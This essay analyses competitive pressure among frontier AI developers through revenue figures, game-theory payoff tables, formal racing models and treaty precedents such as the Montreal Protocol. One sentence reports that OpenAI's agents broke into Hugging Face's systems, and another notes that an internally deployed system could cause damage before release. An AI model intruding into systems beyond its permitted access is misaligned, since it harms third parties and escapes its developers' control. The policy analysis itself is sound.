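# Can institutional design overcome competitive pressure to develop frontier AI quickly?

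## What competitive pressure is and what an institution could change

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies train these systems, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (or SpaceXAI), and AI policy writers call them frontier developers. They compete for customers, capital and researchers, while the governments of the United States and China treat their progress as a matter of national power. Competitive pressure is the loss of revenue, capital, staff, influence or security that an actor can expect if it slows down and its rivals do not. Institutional design means choosing rules, owners, overseers and penalties so that actors gain from behaving differently.

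Whether institutional design can overcome competitive pressure became a practical question in 2026, when leading developers asked for outside limits on their own speed while continuing to build. Anthropic called in June for a global mechanism to pause development, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies later signed a petition for an international framework that could slow it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories said their employers had not stopped because no lab could let up alone under "intense competitive pressure". In September, within three days of OpenAI releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that no lab could responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

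Racing means developing AI as fast as possible because rivals might otherwise get ahead. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing some class of AI systems.

### Where the pressure comes from

Revenue is the easiest source of competitive pressure to measure. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), though the two companies have historically counted revenue differently. Both also publish or leak their annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to the company filing cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion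 in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's own outlook. People familiar with the matter attributed that largely to the weak debut of its GPT-6.2 model, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

A developer's income depends heavily on its latest release. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, it would lose less than that share of its revenue, because many customers moved from an older Claude model and would have stayed with it had there been nothing newer. How many would leave depends on what rivals offered in the meantime.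 Open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail closed ones by only about four months on average, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that TechCentral.ie cites.

Investors are a second source of pressure. They matter so much because developers must book compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI) years ahead. Anthropic has disclosed about $895.4 billion of commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure, some $70 billion of it due within twelve months, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), four of the companies that build the data centres, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than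 a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole of 2026.

A company with bills this large has promised its investors growth. In October OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). When the November figure came out, it contributed to a sell-off that took 5.2% off South Korea's main share index in a day, as NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reported. Yet shareholders do not always push for speed. The big technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their autumn results because investors were alarmed by their spending on AI, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the *Financial Times*. Investors want earnings, so they push companies to race for as long as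 the newest model earns the most.

The effect of losing staff is harder to quantify. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share-sale filing, thezvi points out that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and over $6.6 million in yearly revenue for each of them. Losing a small research team could therefore be expensive. But we can only guess how many people would leave a developer because it slowed down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose departure from Anthropic made news in September, left for the opposite reason, because he thought that it and OpenAI were racing.

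The last source of pressure is rivalry between states, which no company controls. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September. The London policy institute Chatham House describes a deadlock. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to constrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This rivalry affects a company indirectly but strongly, because a government afraid of falling behind is unlikely to impose the limit the company says it wants.

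Companies can still sometimes hold back on their own. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. OpenAI paused some of its own training after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But a single delay sets a company back much less than years of slower development, which the companies say they cannot sustain alone.

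### A game with two players

A simple game-theory model makes the claim precise. In it, two developers, A and B, each choose once between slowing down and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below, which are invented for illustration, show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

| | Basic game | With a penalty of 1.5 for racing | A lone racer shares the risk of disaster |
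|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B slows | 4, 0 | 2.5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A slows, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 2.5 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 1 |

In the basic game, two labs, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing leaves A better off by 1 whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the labs' situation.

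This game accounts for much of the puzzle of 2026. A player races but would gladly agree to a limit on both players, since a payoff of 3 is better than 1, so it isn't hypocritical to race while asking for a limit. A player who resists the means of enforcing a limit on everyone should raise suspicion. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, made roughly this complaint when he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company may have honest objections to a particular bill, but Bores's example is better evidence about motives than any public statement.

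Now suppose an authority charges each player a penalty for racing. Racing gains a player 1 whatever the other does, so any penalty above 1 makes slowing the better choice. With a penalty of 1.5, if B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 2.5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and −0.5 by racing. The same holds for B, so both slow and neither pays the penalty.

The last column changes only the payoff for racing alone, which drops from 4 to 2 because a developer that races alone may still cause a disaster that engulfs it along with everyone else. Slowing is now the best reply to a rival that slows, as it would be with any payoff below 3, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. The outcomes where both slow and where both race are therefore stable, and which one occurs depends on what the players expect of each other. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing gives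 A an average payoff of 3*p* and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so slowing is better once *p* exceeds one half. In this version the players need assurance about each other more than they need punishment, but a mild penalty still helps. A penalty of 0.5 for racing, which would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, lowers the confidence that A needs from one half to one quarter.

Which version fits depends on what the players believe, and they disagree. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Pachocki wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". The last column describes players who think this way. Bessent thought that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else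 matters", which implies a payoff far below 0 for the player left behind. If that payoff is −4 and the shared risk of disaster stays the same, A must be more than five-sixths sure that B will slow down before slowing makes sense for A. Cooperation is still possible when players fear losing, but they need to be more confident in each other.

Dynamic models of racing account for the fact that real developers choose again every few months and watch each other's progress. The game also covers choices between kinds of AI. A system is opaque if its developers cannot tell from its internal workings why it behaves as it does. A developer that gives up time or capability to build a less opaque system, while its rivals do not, is in the same position as the player that slows alone.

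### Four questions for any rule

An institution can alter whom its rules bind, what competitors can see of each other, what they gain or lose by their choices, and who may change the rules. Four questions therefore apply to any treaty, statute, company charter or pledge: whom it binds, whether others can see a breach, what consequences a breach brings, and whether anyone can loosen the rules under pressure.

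In the basic game, the outcome depends on whom a rule binds. If the penalty of 1.5 applies only to A, A slows while B races, so A gets 0 and B gets 4. A common rule, a limit that binds every competitor, gives both of them 3. Anthropic appears to reason this way. By thezvi's reading of its filing, the company will admit embedded evaluators (independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and practices) on its own, but will pace its development only if the whole industry does.

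Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. A penalty deters only in proportion to the chance of being caught. If a penalty above 1 is enough when every breach is caught, it must exceed 2 when an inspector finds half of all breaches, and 10 when the inspector finds one in ten. Where the players mainly lack assurance, verification can be enough with little or no punishment, since A needs only good grounds for expecting B to slow. Governments are currently badly equipped to verify compliance. Chatham House notes that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which it estimates is less than the major private labs spend in a week, and that regulators mostly rely on what developers choose to report or let them examine.

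The penalty for a breach has to match the gain from racing. A fine of a few million dollars is far too small for a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue, but exclusion from a large market or from the supply of chips might be enough. In the basic game, a reward of more than 1 for slowing down has the same effect as a penalty of more than 1 for racing.

The last question, who can loosen the rule, is easy to overlook because a rule may look strong when it is announced. If the people under competitive pressure can also rewrite the rule, that pressure will push them to loosen it. Mission-bound firms, whose charter, owners or board are meant to put a public purpose above profit, try to address this problem from inside the company. One legal form for them is the US public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit but can decide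 how much weight each gets. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's stated benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment for as long as it took to be confident of safety, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." As worded, the promise binds only Anthropic, includes no penalty for breaking it, and lets the company judge when it is confident enough. Amodei may well keep it, but it doesn't change what rivals do. Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus, as TechCentral.ie reported, that its own caution might leave its models improving more slowly than those of rivals who accept no such limits.

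### Whether "race" is the right picture

All of this assumes that getting ahead is worth a great deal. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, dispute that, mainly with regard to the United States and China. They argue that AI, unlike a race, has no finish line, and that a country's lead is temporary unless it conquers or permanently disables the other side. Knowledge also spreads to rivals. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it kept its methods quiet, but the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Moving faster can therefore help rivals move faster too. Arbel and Tokson add that customers switch easily between models, so an early lead brings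 no lasting monopoly, and that talk of a race is partly self-fulfilling, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds with its own.

If they are right, the payoff of 4 for racing alone shrinks because the prize is brief, and the payoff of 0 for slowing alone rises because that player can later copy the leader at a fraction of the cost. If the first falls below 3 and the second rises above 1, slowing becomes the best choice whatever the other player does, and no penalty is needed. Even if the payoffs change less than that, Bessent's argument loses most of its force, and pacing, safety standards and ordinary regulation can be judged by their benefits and drawbacks like any other choice. Arbel and Tokson also suspect that the race gives developers a convenient excuse for neglecting safety.

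Arbel and Tokson's case is stronger for governments than for companies. Companies compete even without a finish line, and when most of a developer's revenue comes from models under six months old, a four-month lead is worth a lot of money. Arbel and Tokson accept that normal competitive pressures would continue even if people stopped calling AI development a race. They also concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, because those leads rest on industrial capacity, capital and tacit manufacturing skill. They say AI, by contrast, spreads through papers, public interfaces and the poaching of researchers. That contrast is hard to reconcile with the $720–740 billion of capital spending planned for 2026, since competitors can't get data centres from published research.

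The exception that could matter most is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which then do the same. If each generation sped up the next, a small lead might grow instead of fading. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns in technology usually diminish and because chips and electricity would remain bottlenecks. They expect rivals would catch up once their own systems entered the same cycle. Anthropic seems to be planning for a different outcome. According to thezvi, Anthropic presents self-improvement in its filing as the core of its business and claims that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A developer that believes this will value a few months' lead far above 4, and a penalty sized for an ordinary product market will not deter it.

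## When rival developers would slow down: what the formal models find

The two-player game started from made-up payoffs. Formal models of AI races derive the payoffs from more basic factors, such as how much a lead earns, how dangerous speed is, and how soon rivals notice what a developer is doing. These models show which factors determine whether a developer slows down, and so what a rule would have to change, but not how dangerous AI really is.

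### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability *c* at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

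Suppose *n* teams are racing and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ measures how much capability matters relative to safety cuts in deciding the winner. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds a risk ε of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ reaches *en*. More teams and more enmity therefore raise the risk. A larger μ lowers it, because cutting safety then does less to help a team win.

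Knowledge makes things worse in most cases. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team cuts safety to compensate if it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead if it sees a rival close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and the winner from a large field is rarely weak. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

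The Chicago model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), covers how firms allocate money and compute rather than which precautions they take. Firms racing towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) divide these scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

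This can be rational because a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, as Wioletta Dziuda explains in an account from the university's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). To take invented numbers, suppose a firm values winning with a safe AGI at 10 and a catastrophe at −20, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. If the firm drops out, it still faces the 40% chance of catastrophe and expects −8. If it races with an even chance of winning, it expects −5, which is better than −8. It would quit only if its exit cut the chance of catastrophe to below 25%.

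*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a similar result and calls the range where it occurs the "suicide region". The leader pays a cost to deploy first and keeps most of the AI's value if it turns out safe. The follower gets the rest, and both suffer the same loss if it turns out unsafe. A firm bears that loss whether it leads or follows, so the loss doesn't affect its choice between the two. Suppose deployment costs 10, the follower's share is 20%, the AI is safe with probability 80%, and the loss is 100. The formulas in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) imply that a firm wants to lead once the AI is worth about 21, although leading has a positive expected value only above about 47. Kapelko proposes to close this gap with a voluntary body that arranges joint work between labs, charges each deal for the danger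 its speed-up adds, and spends the money on safety research. The scheme needs safety research that doesn't also make AI more capable, but much safety research does.

The Chicago model gives more reason for hope about individual restraint. If one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and slower development, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Amodei's promise to pace Anthropic's development gives rivals little reason to do so, because the company itself judges whether it has kept the promise and faces no penalty for breaking it. The model also suggests that limiting compute could increase risk when there are few firms. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but in that case they also lower the risk, because firms can put them into safety as well as speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see a case for fewer competitors with more resources,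 and for a cautious public project alongside them.

Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may hold back so that a rival bears the expense of experimenting, although the advantage of moving first can push firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are closely correlated. For frontier developers, the incentive to move first looks much stronger because they earn so much from their newest models.

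### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team chooses once and never responds to the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speeds at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

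There is no risk of disaster while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, both firms face the same hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the existing systems remain too capable until safety catches up.

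Before any disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns a profit of exp(αA − βB), where α > β > 0. Its profit therefore grows at rate α when it alone races, shrinks at rate β when only its rival races, and grows at rate α − β when both race. Firms discount future profit at rate *r*.

Take two firms that stand level, exactly at the threshold. If both pace, their capabilities rise at rate *g*, their profits grow at *g*(α − β), and they run no risk. Measured against today's profit, the whole stream is worth

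1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow at the full α − β. With a constant hazard λ, the chance that disaster wipes out later profits acts like extra discounting, and the stream is worth

1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, that is, when *r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* + λ − (α − β). The discount rate cancels out, and the condition becomes

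λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing, and the left-hand side is the danger they avoid.

Suppose α − β is 0.2, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.3, with time in years. Profits then grow at 20% a year under racing and 10% under pacing, so pacing is better only if the hazard exceeds 0.1. Pacing is worth 1/0.2, or 5 times today's annual profit. With a hazard of 0.05, about a 5% chance of disaster in a year, racing is worth 1/0.15, or 6.7 times today's annual profit. With a hazard of 0.2, about an 18% chance, racing is worth 1/0.3, or 3.3 times. This comparison covers only joint payoffs, so it shows which path the firms would prefer to take together but not whether either firm would deviate from it.

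For that, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, pairs of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, they summarise it by the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. Three outcomes are possible:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. A firm that races alone sets the frontier, so it faces the same danger as if both raced, and it earns at least as much. Its rival can do nothing to take that away.
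- If it lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, pacing and racing are both stable.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not, because a firm gains from a short spell at the threshold even against a rival that never stops.

The upper limit contains α alone because a firm that slows down by itself is still hurt just as much by its rival's progress. In the example with a hazard of 0.2, the outcome therefore depends on α, which the joint comparison did not need. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the upper limit is 0.25, so both paths are stable. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the limit is 0.15 and racing is no longer stable. Joint payoffs are identical in these two industries, but in the first, each firm's progress takes more from the other, so firms may race at higher hazards merely because they expect each other to.

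The middle case is the assurance problem from the two-player game. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead can wait at the threshold until its rival catches up. If both then pace, the wait leads to lasting safety. If the rival keeps racing, waiting earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing at once, so it doesn't wait. The loss from waiting is only about 1.5%, which suggests that a small reward or penalty could sometimes be enough to make the leader wait.

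Starting late can rule out pacing even where pacing is an equilibrium. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, a pause would mean giving up so much growth, and being exposed to the hazard for so long while safety catches up, that firms prefer to keep racing. Faster safety research, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing, but none guarantees it. When the hazard rises in proportion to distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

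### Why hidden progress matters

Firms can keep each other pacing by threatening to race forever if the other stops. The threat works only if a breach is detected soon. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between internal development and deployment. A new model earns money and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it. During a lag of length L, a cheating firm can race in secret and build a lead of L(1 − *g*), which is permanent by the time its rival responds.

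With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and the other values as before, their formula gives the longest secrecy lag at which developers would keep to pacing. That limit is about 4.6 years at a hazard of 0.2, but only about eight months at 0.12, just above the minimum for pacing. Secrecy therefore matters most where the case for pacing is already marginal. If the hazard is low enough for racing to be the better joint path, revealing everything doesn't help, and if it is above the upper limit, developers would keep to pacing whatever the lag.

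Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting in an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. *Racing to the Precipice* found that information raised the risk, but its teams learned about one another's ability before making a single irrevocable choice, so they could use the information only to adjust how much risk they took. In the later model, a firm learns what its rival has done in time to respond. An evaluator provides this useful kind of information by confirming that a developer has kept to an agreed pace, whereas announcing only that a rival is two months behind might speed up the leader.

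The lag model makes secrecy look safer than it is because it treats an AI system as dangerous only after deployment. A system with access to a company's own computers can do damage before any customer uses it, so the lag would hide some of the danger as well as the lead.

### Three labs competing for a prize

Fudenberg and Koh's model lets the hazard take any value. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives it numerical values in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan models three labs during a "takeoff period" that begins with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, puts 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Compute doubles every six months, and better models speed up the research that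 produces their successors.

Keeping a capable model in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every gain in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks. If the labs slow down, they know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, which lowers risk, but they spend longer at that level, which raises it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

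Whoever leads the market at the end wins a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, up from one third. Gan then calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard for a lab to accept it. Under a common rule that moves all three labs together, the delay must reduce the hazard by 0.25% a month to make up for getting paid later. Competition for the prize doesn't affect this figure, since one of the labs will win it anyway. A racing lab needs a reduction of 8.3%. It counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, which triples the 0.25% to 0.75%, and the risk of losing the prize adds another 7.5%.

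If the three labs race, the takeoff period takes 18 months. Under the common rule that maximises their combined payoff, it takes 69. The model gives these results for different rules:

| What the labs do | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| All three race, with a mandatory 25% safety share | 75% | 53.6% |
| One lab cuts research to 0.06% | 35% at each rival | 57% |
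| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule with no deadline | 0.06% | 5.8% |

With a 25% safety share as well, the common rule brings the chance of catastrophe down to 4.1%.

The rule with no deadline is close to a halt. Labs would spend less than a thousandth of their compute on capability research for almost six years, and much of the progress would come from growth in the total supply of compute. A government or an industry body would find it far easier to get agreement on the 12-month version, which takes 30 months in all and achieves 28 of the 69 percentage points.

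A safety requirement that doesn't limit speed also reduces the danger, but labs offset part of the gain by racing harder. When a quarter of their compute is reserved for safety, they put all the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. This part of the result is hard to believe because the labs' payoff in the model excludes customer revenue, so they lose nothing by abandoning their customers. No real developer could afford to do that. The direction of the effect is more plausible than its size, since speed becomes more attractive if safety makes it less dangerous. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit.

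One lab's restraint achieves about 27% of what the same restriction would achieve if it bound every lab. By Gan's formulas, that lab's chance of winning the prize falls from one third to about 1%, and its expected payoff drops by roughly a fifth even after counting the lower risk of catastrophe. Each rival's payoff more than doubles. So a lab may leave restraint to others even if it knows that its own would make everyone safer. Whether rivals slow down at all depends on the size of the prize. In the main case, a small cut in one lab's speed leaves its rivals' best speed unchanged. With a smaller prize, they would speed up in response.

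Risk also rises with the number of labs. In the model, two racing labs spend 11% of their compute on capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four labs spend 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance. This assumes that an extra lab adds no danger of its own at a given speed. If it does, each lab may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises with each added lab, up to five.

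The most surprising result is that open source would lead labs to slow voluntarily to the pace of the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings at once, all would work from the same frontier. No lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve its odds of the prize. And since a lab's research would advance every lab equally, that lab would share in the danger to the same degree as in the benefit of arriving sooner.

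In practice, companies are much less open than this. Those that release open models do so after a delay, keep some research private, and can't stop foreign competitors from using what they do share. Any one of these gives developers a reason to race again. Even so, the mechanism supports Arbel and Tokson's point that the faster findings spread, the less a lead is worth.

### How much rests on the inputs

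Gan calls the baseline illustrative. The 18 months, the 75%, the three companies and the effect of a safety regime are all judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the 50% research share, then adjusts the prize's sensitivity to speed until racing labs choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce a race that fast, but provides no independent evidence that the contest is that strong.

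Changing the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25% shrinks the benefit of the common rule from 69 percentage points to 21. It also changes what explains the race. Gan measures the contest's contribution by removing it and seeing how much of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule disappears, but the answer depends on whether the labs' neglect of the danger to others goes before it or after it:

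| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Contest removed first | Contest removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

Competition for the prize and labs' neglect of the danger they create multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will chase the same prize much harder, so there is no single correct way to calculate how much each cause contributes. Different policies address each cause. Sharing the prize among the labs addresses the competition, while making a lab pay for all the danger it creates addresses the neglect.

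The model cannot be fitted to takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, because no level of sensitivity to the prize then makes spending 50% on research a stable choice. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month at a given level of capability is riskier and labs have more reason to hurry through. If the contest is instead kept at its original strength, labs spend the maximum of 95% on research in takeoffs of 9 or 12 months. The AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the takeoff period range from 9 to 18 months, so takeoffs this short are not a remote possibility.

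The calibration also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%. These aren't directly comparable to the model's probability, which assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens and so should be higher. But someone who puts the risk near the survey medians can't rely on the 91% or the 69% to explain why labs race.

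### What holds in more than one model

In several models, the prospect of a catastrophe that would ruin every competitor doesn't by itself make them stop racing. This result appears in the Chicago model, Tan's suicide region, Gan's calibration and the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Fudenberg and Koh also find that when the hazard is high enough, constant racing is no longer worthwhile. More competitors usually mean more danger, though Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own strength. Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms, so they cannot confirm how the number of competitors affects the danger.

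The models differ on whether developers could pace themselves without an outside authority. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge collapses because every lab gains by breaking it, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, pacing can sustain itself. The difference comes largely from whether firms can respond to each other. Gan's labs fix their speed once, so no lab can make its restraint depend on what the others do, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and retaliate. Real developers are somewhere in between, because they revise their plans every few months but see little of each other's unreleased work. For them, a common rule is the safer choice, though the case for self-restraint becomes stronger as monitoring improves.

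How much one firm's restraint helps is the least settled question. In the Chicago model, rivals respond to it in a way that makes everyone better off, provided they believe the firm's commitment. In Gan's model, restraint hurts the firm and yields about a quarter of the benefit, and even that depends on the lab keeping to its pace as it falls four years behind. To test the more hopeful view, a company would have to make a commitment that outsiders could check and its own managers couldn't undo.

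In both of the 2026 models that track development over time, slowing down helps only because it allows time for safety to improve, so its value depends on how much safety work is done in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the threshold keeps rising whatever the firms do. In Gan's calibration, if nothing were learned from safety research, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

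In both models, all firms also have the same estimate of the danger, whereas real developers disagree about it. Suppose that in the example with α − β = 0.2, one firm believes the hazard is 0.2 and the other believes it is 0.05. The first would be willing to pace. The second values racing at 6.7 and pacing at 5, and can secure the 6.7 whatever its rival does. Better information about its rival's progress would not change its mind, though evidence about the hazard might. Otherwise, a levy would have to take at least a quarter of its profits from racing to make pacing the better choice.

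## Three earlier attempts to restrain rivals: ozone, nuclear power and biological weapons

We cannot determine from the formal models whether rivals who would all gain from a limit will agree on one and keep it, but three attempts from the 1970s and 1980s have run long enough to judge. In 1987, governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they have since phased out nearly all of them. American electricity companies began inspecting each other's nuclear plants after an accident in 1979, with fairly good results. The 1972 ban on biological weapons did worst, because one of its sponsors secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

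### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in aerosol sprays, refrigerators, air conditioners and foams. CFCs break down the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. A country that gave them up alone would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with everyone. It might also achieve little, because production could move to countries without limits, a problem economists call leakage.

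The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required each party to hold its consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The parties soon tightened these limits. One revision, reproduced in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of treaties, moved the 50% limit up to 1995. The Protocol as later amended allows 25% from 1994 and nothing from 1996, except for essential uses. Developing countries that used small amounts of CFCs got ten extra years to comply.

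The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Within a year of its taking effect, parties had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties, and a ban on importing products containing CFCs was to follow. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties, so those exports counted against its own national allowance. A non-party could avoid the import bans by proving that it met the treaty's limits.

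The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, considers these trade measures the main reason countries joined and complied. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out a later version of his model. An example with invented numbers illustrates it. Suppose there are eleven countries, and each one that joins loses 5 but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 2. Under a trade ban, members and outsiders stop trading with each other, and a country loses 1 for each partner it can no longer trade with. The table shows the payoff to a country deciding whether to join.

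| Other countries in the treaty | Join, no ban | Stay out, no ban | Join, with ban | Stay out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 11 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 17 | 20 | 17 | 10 |

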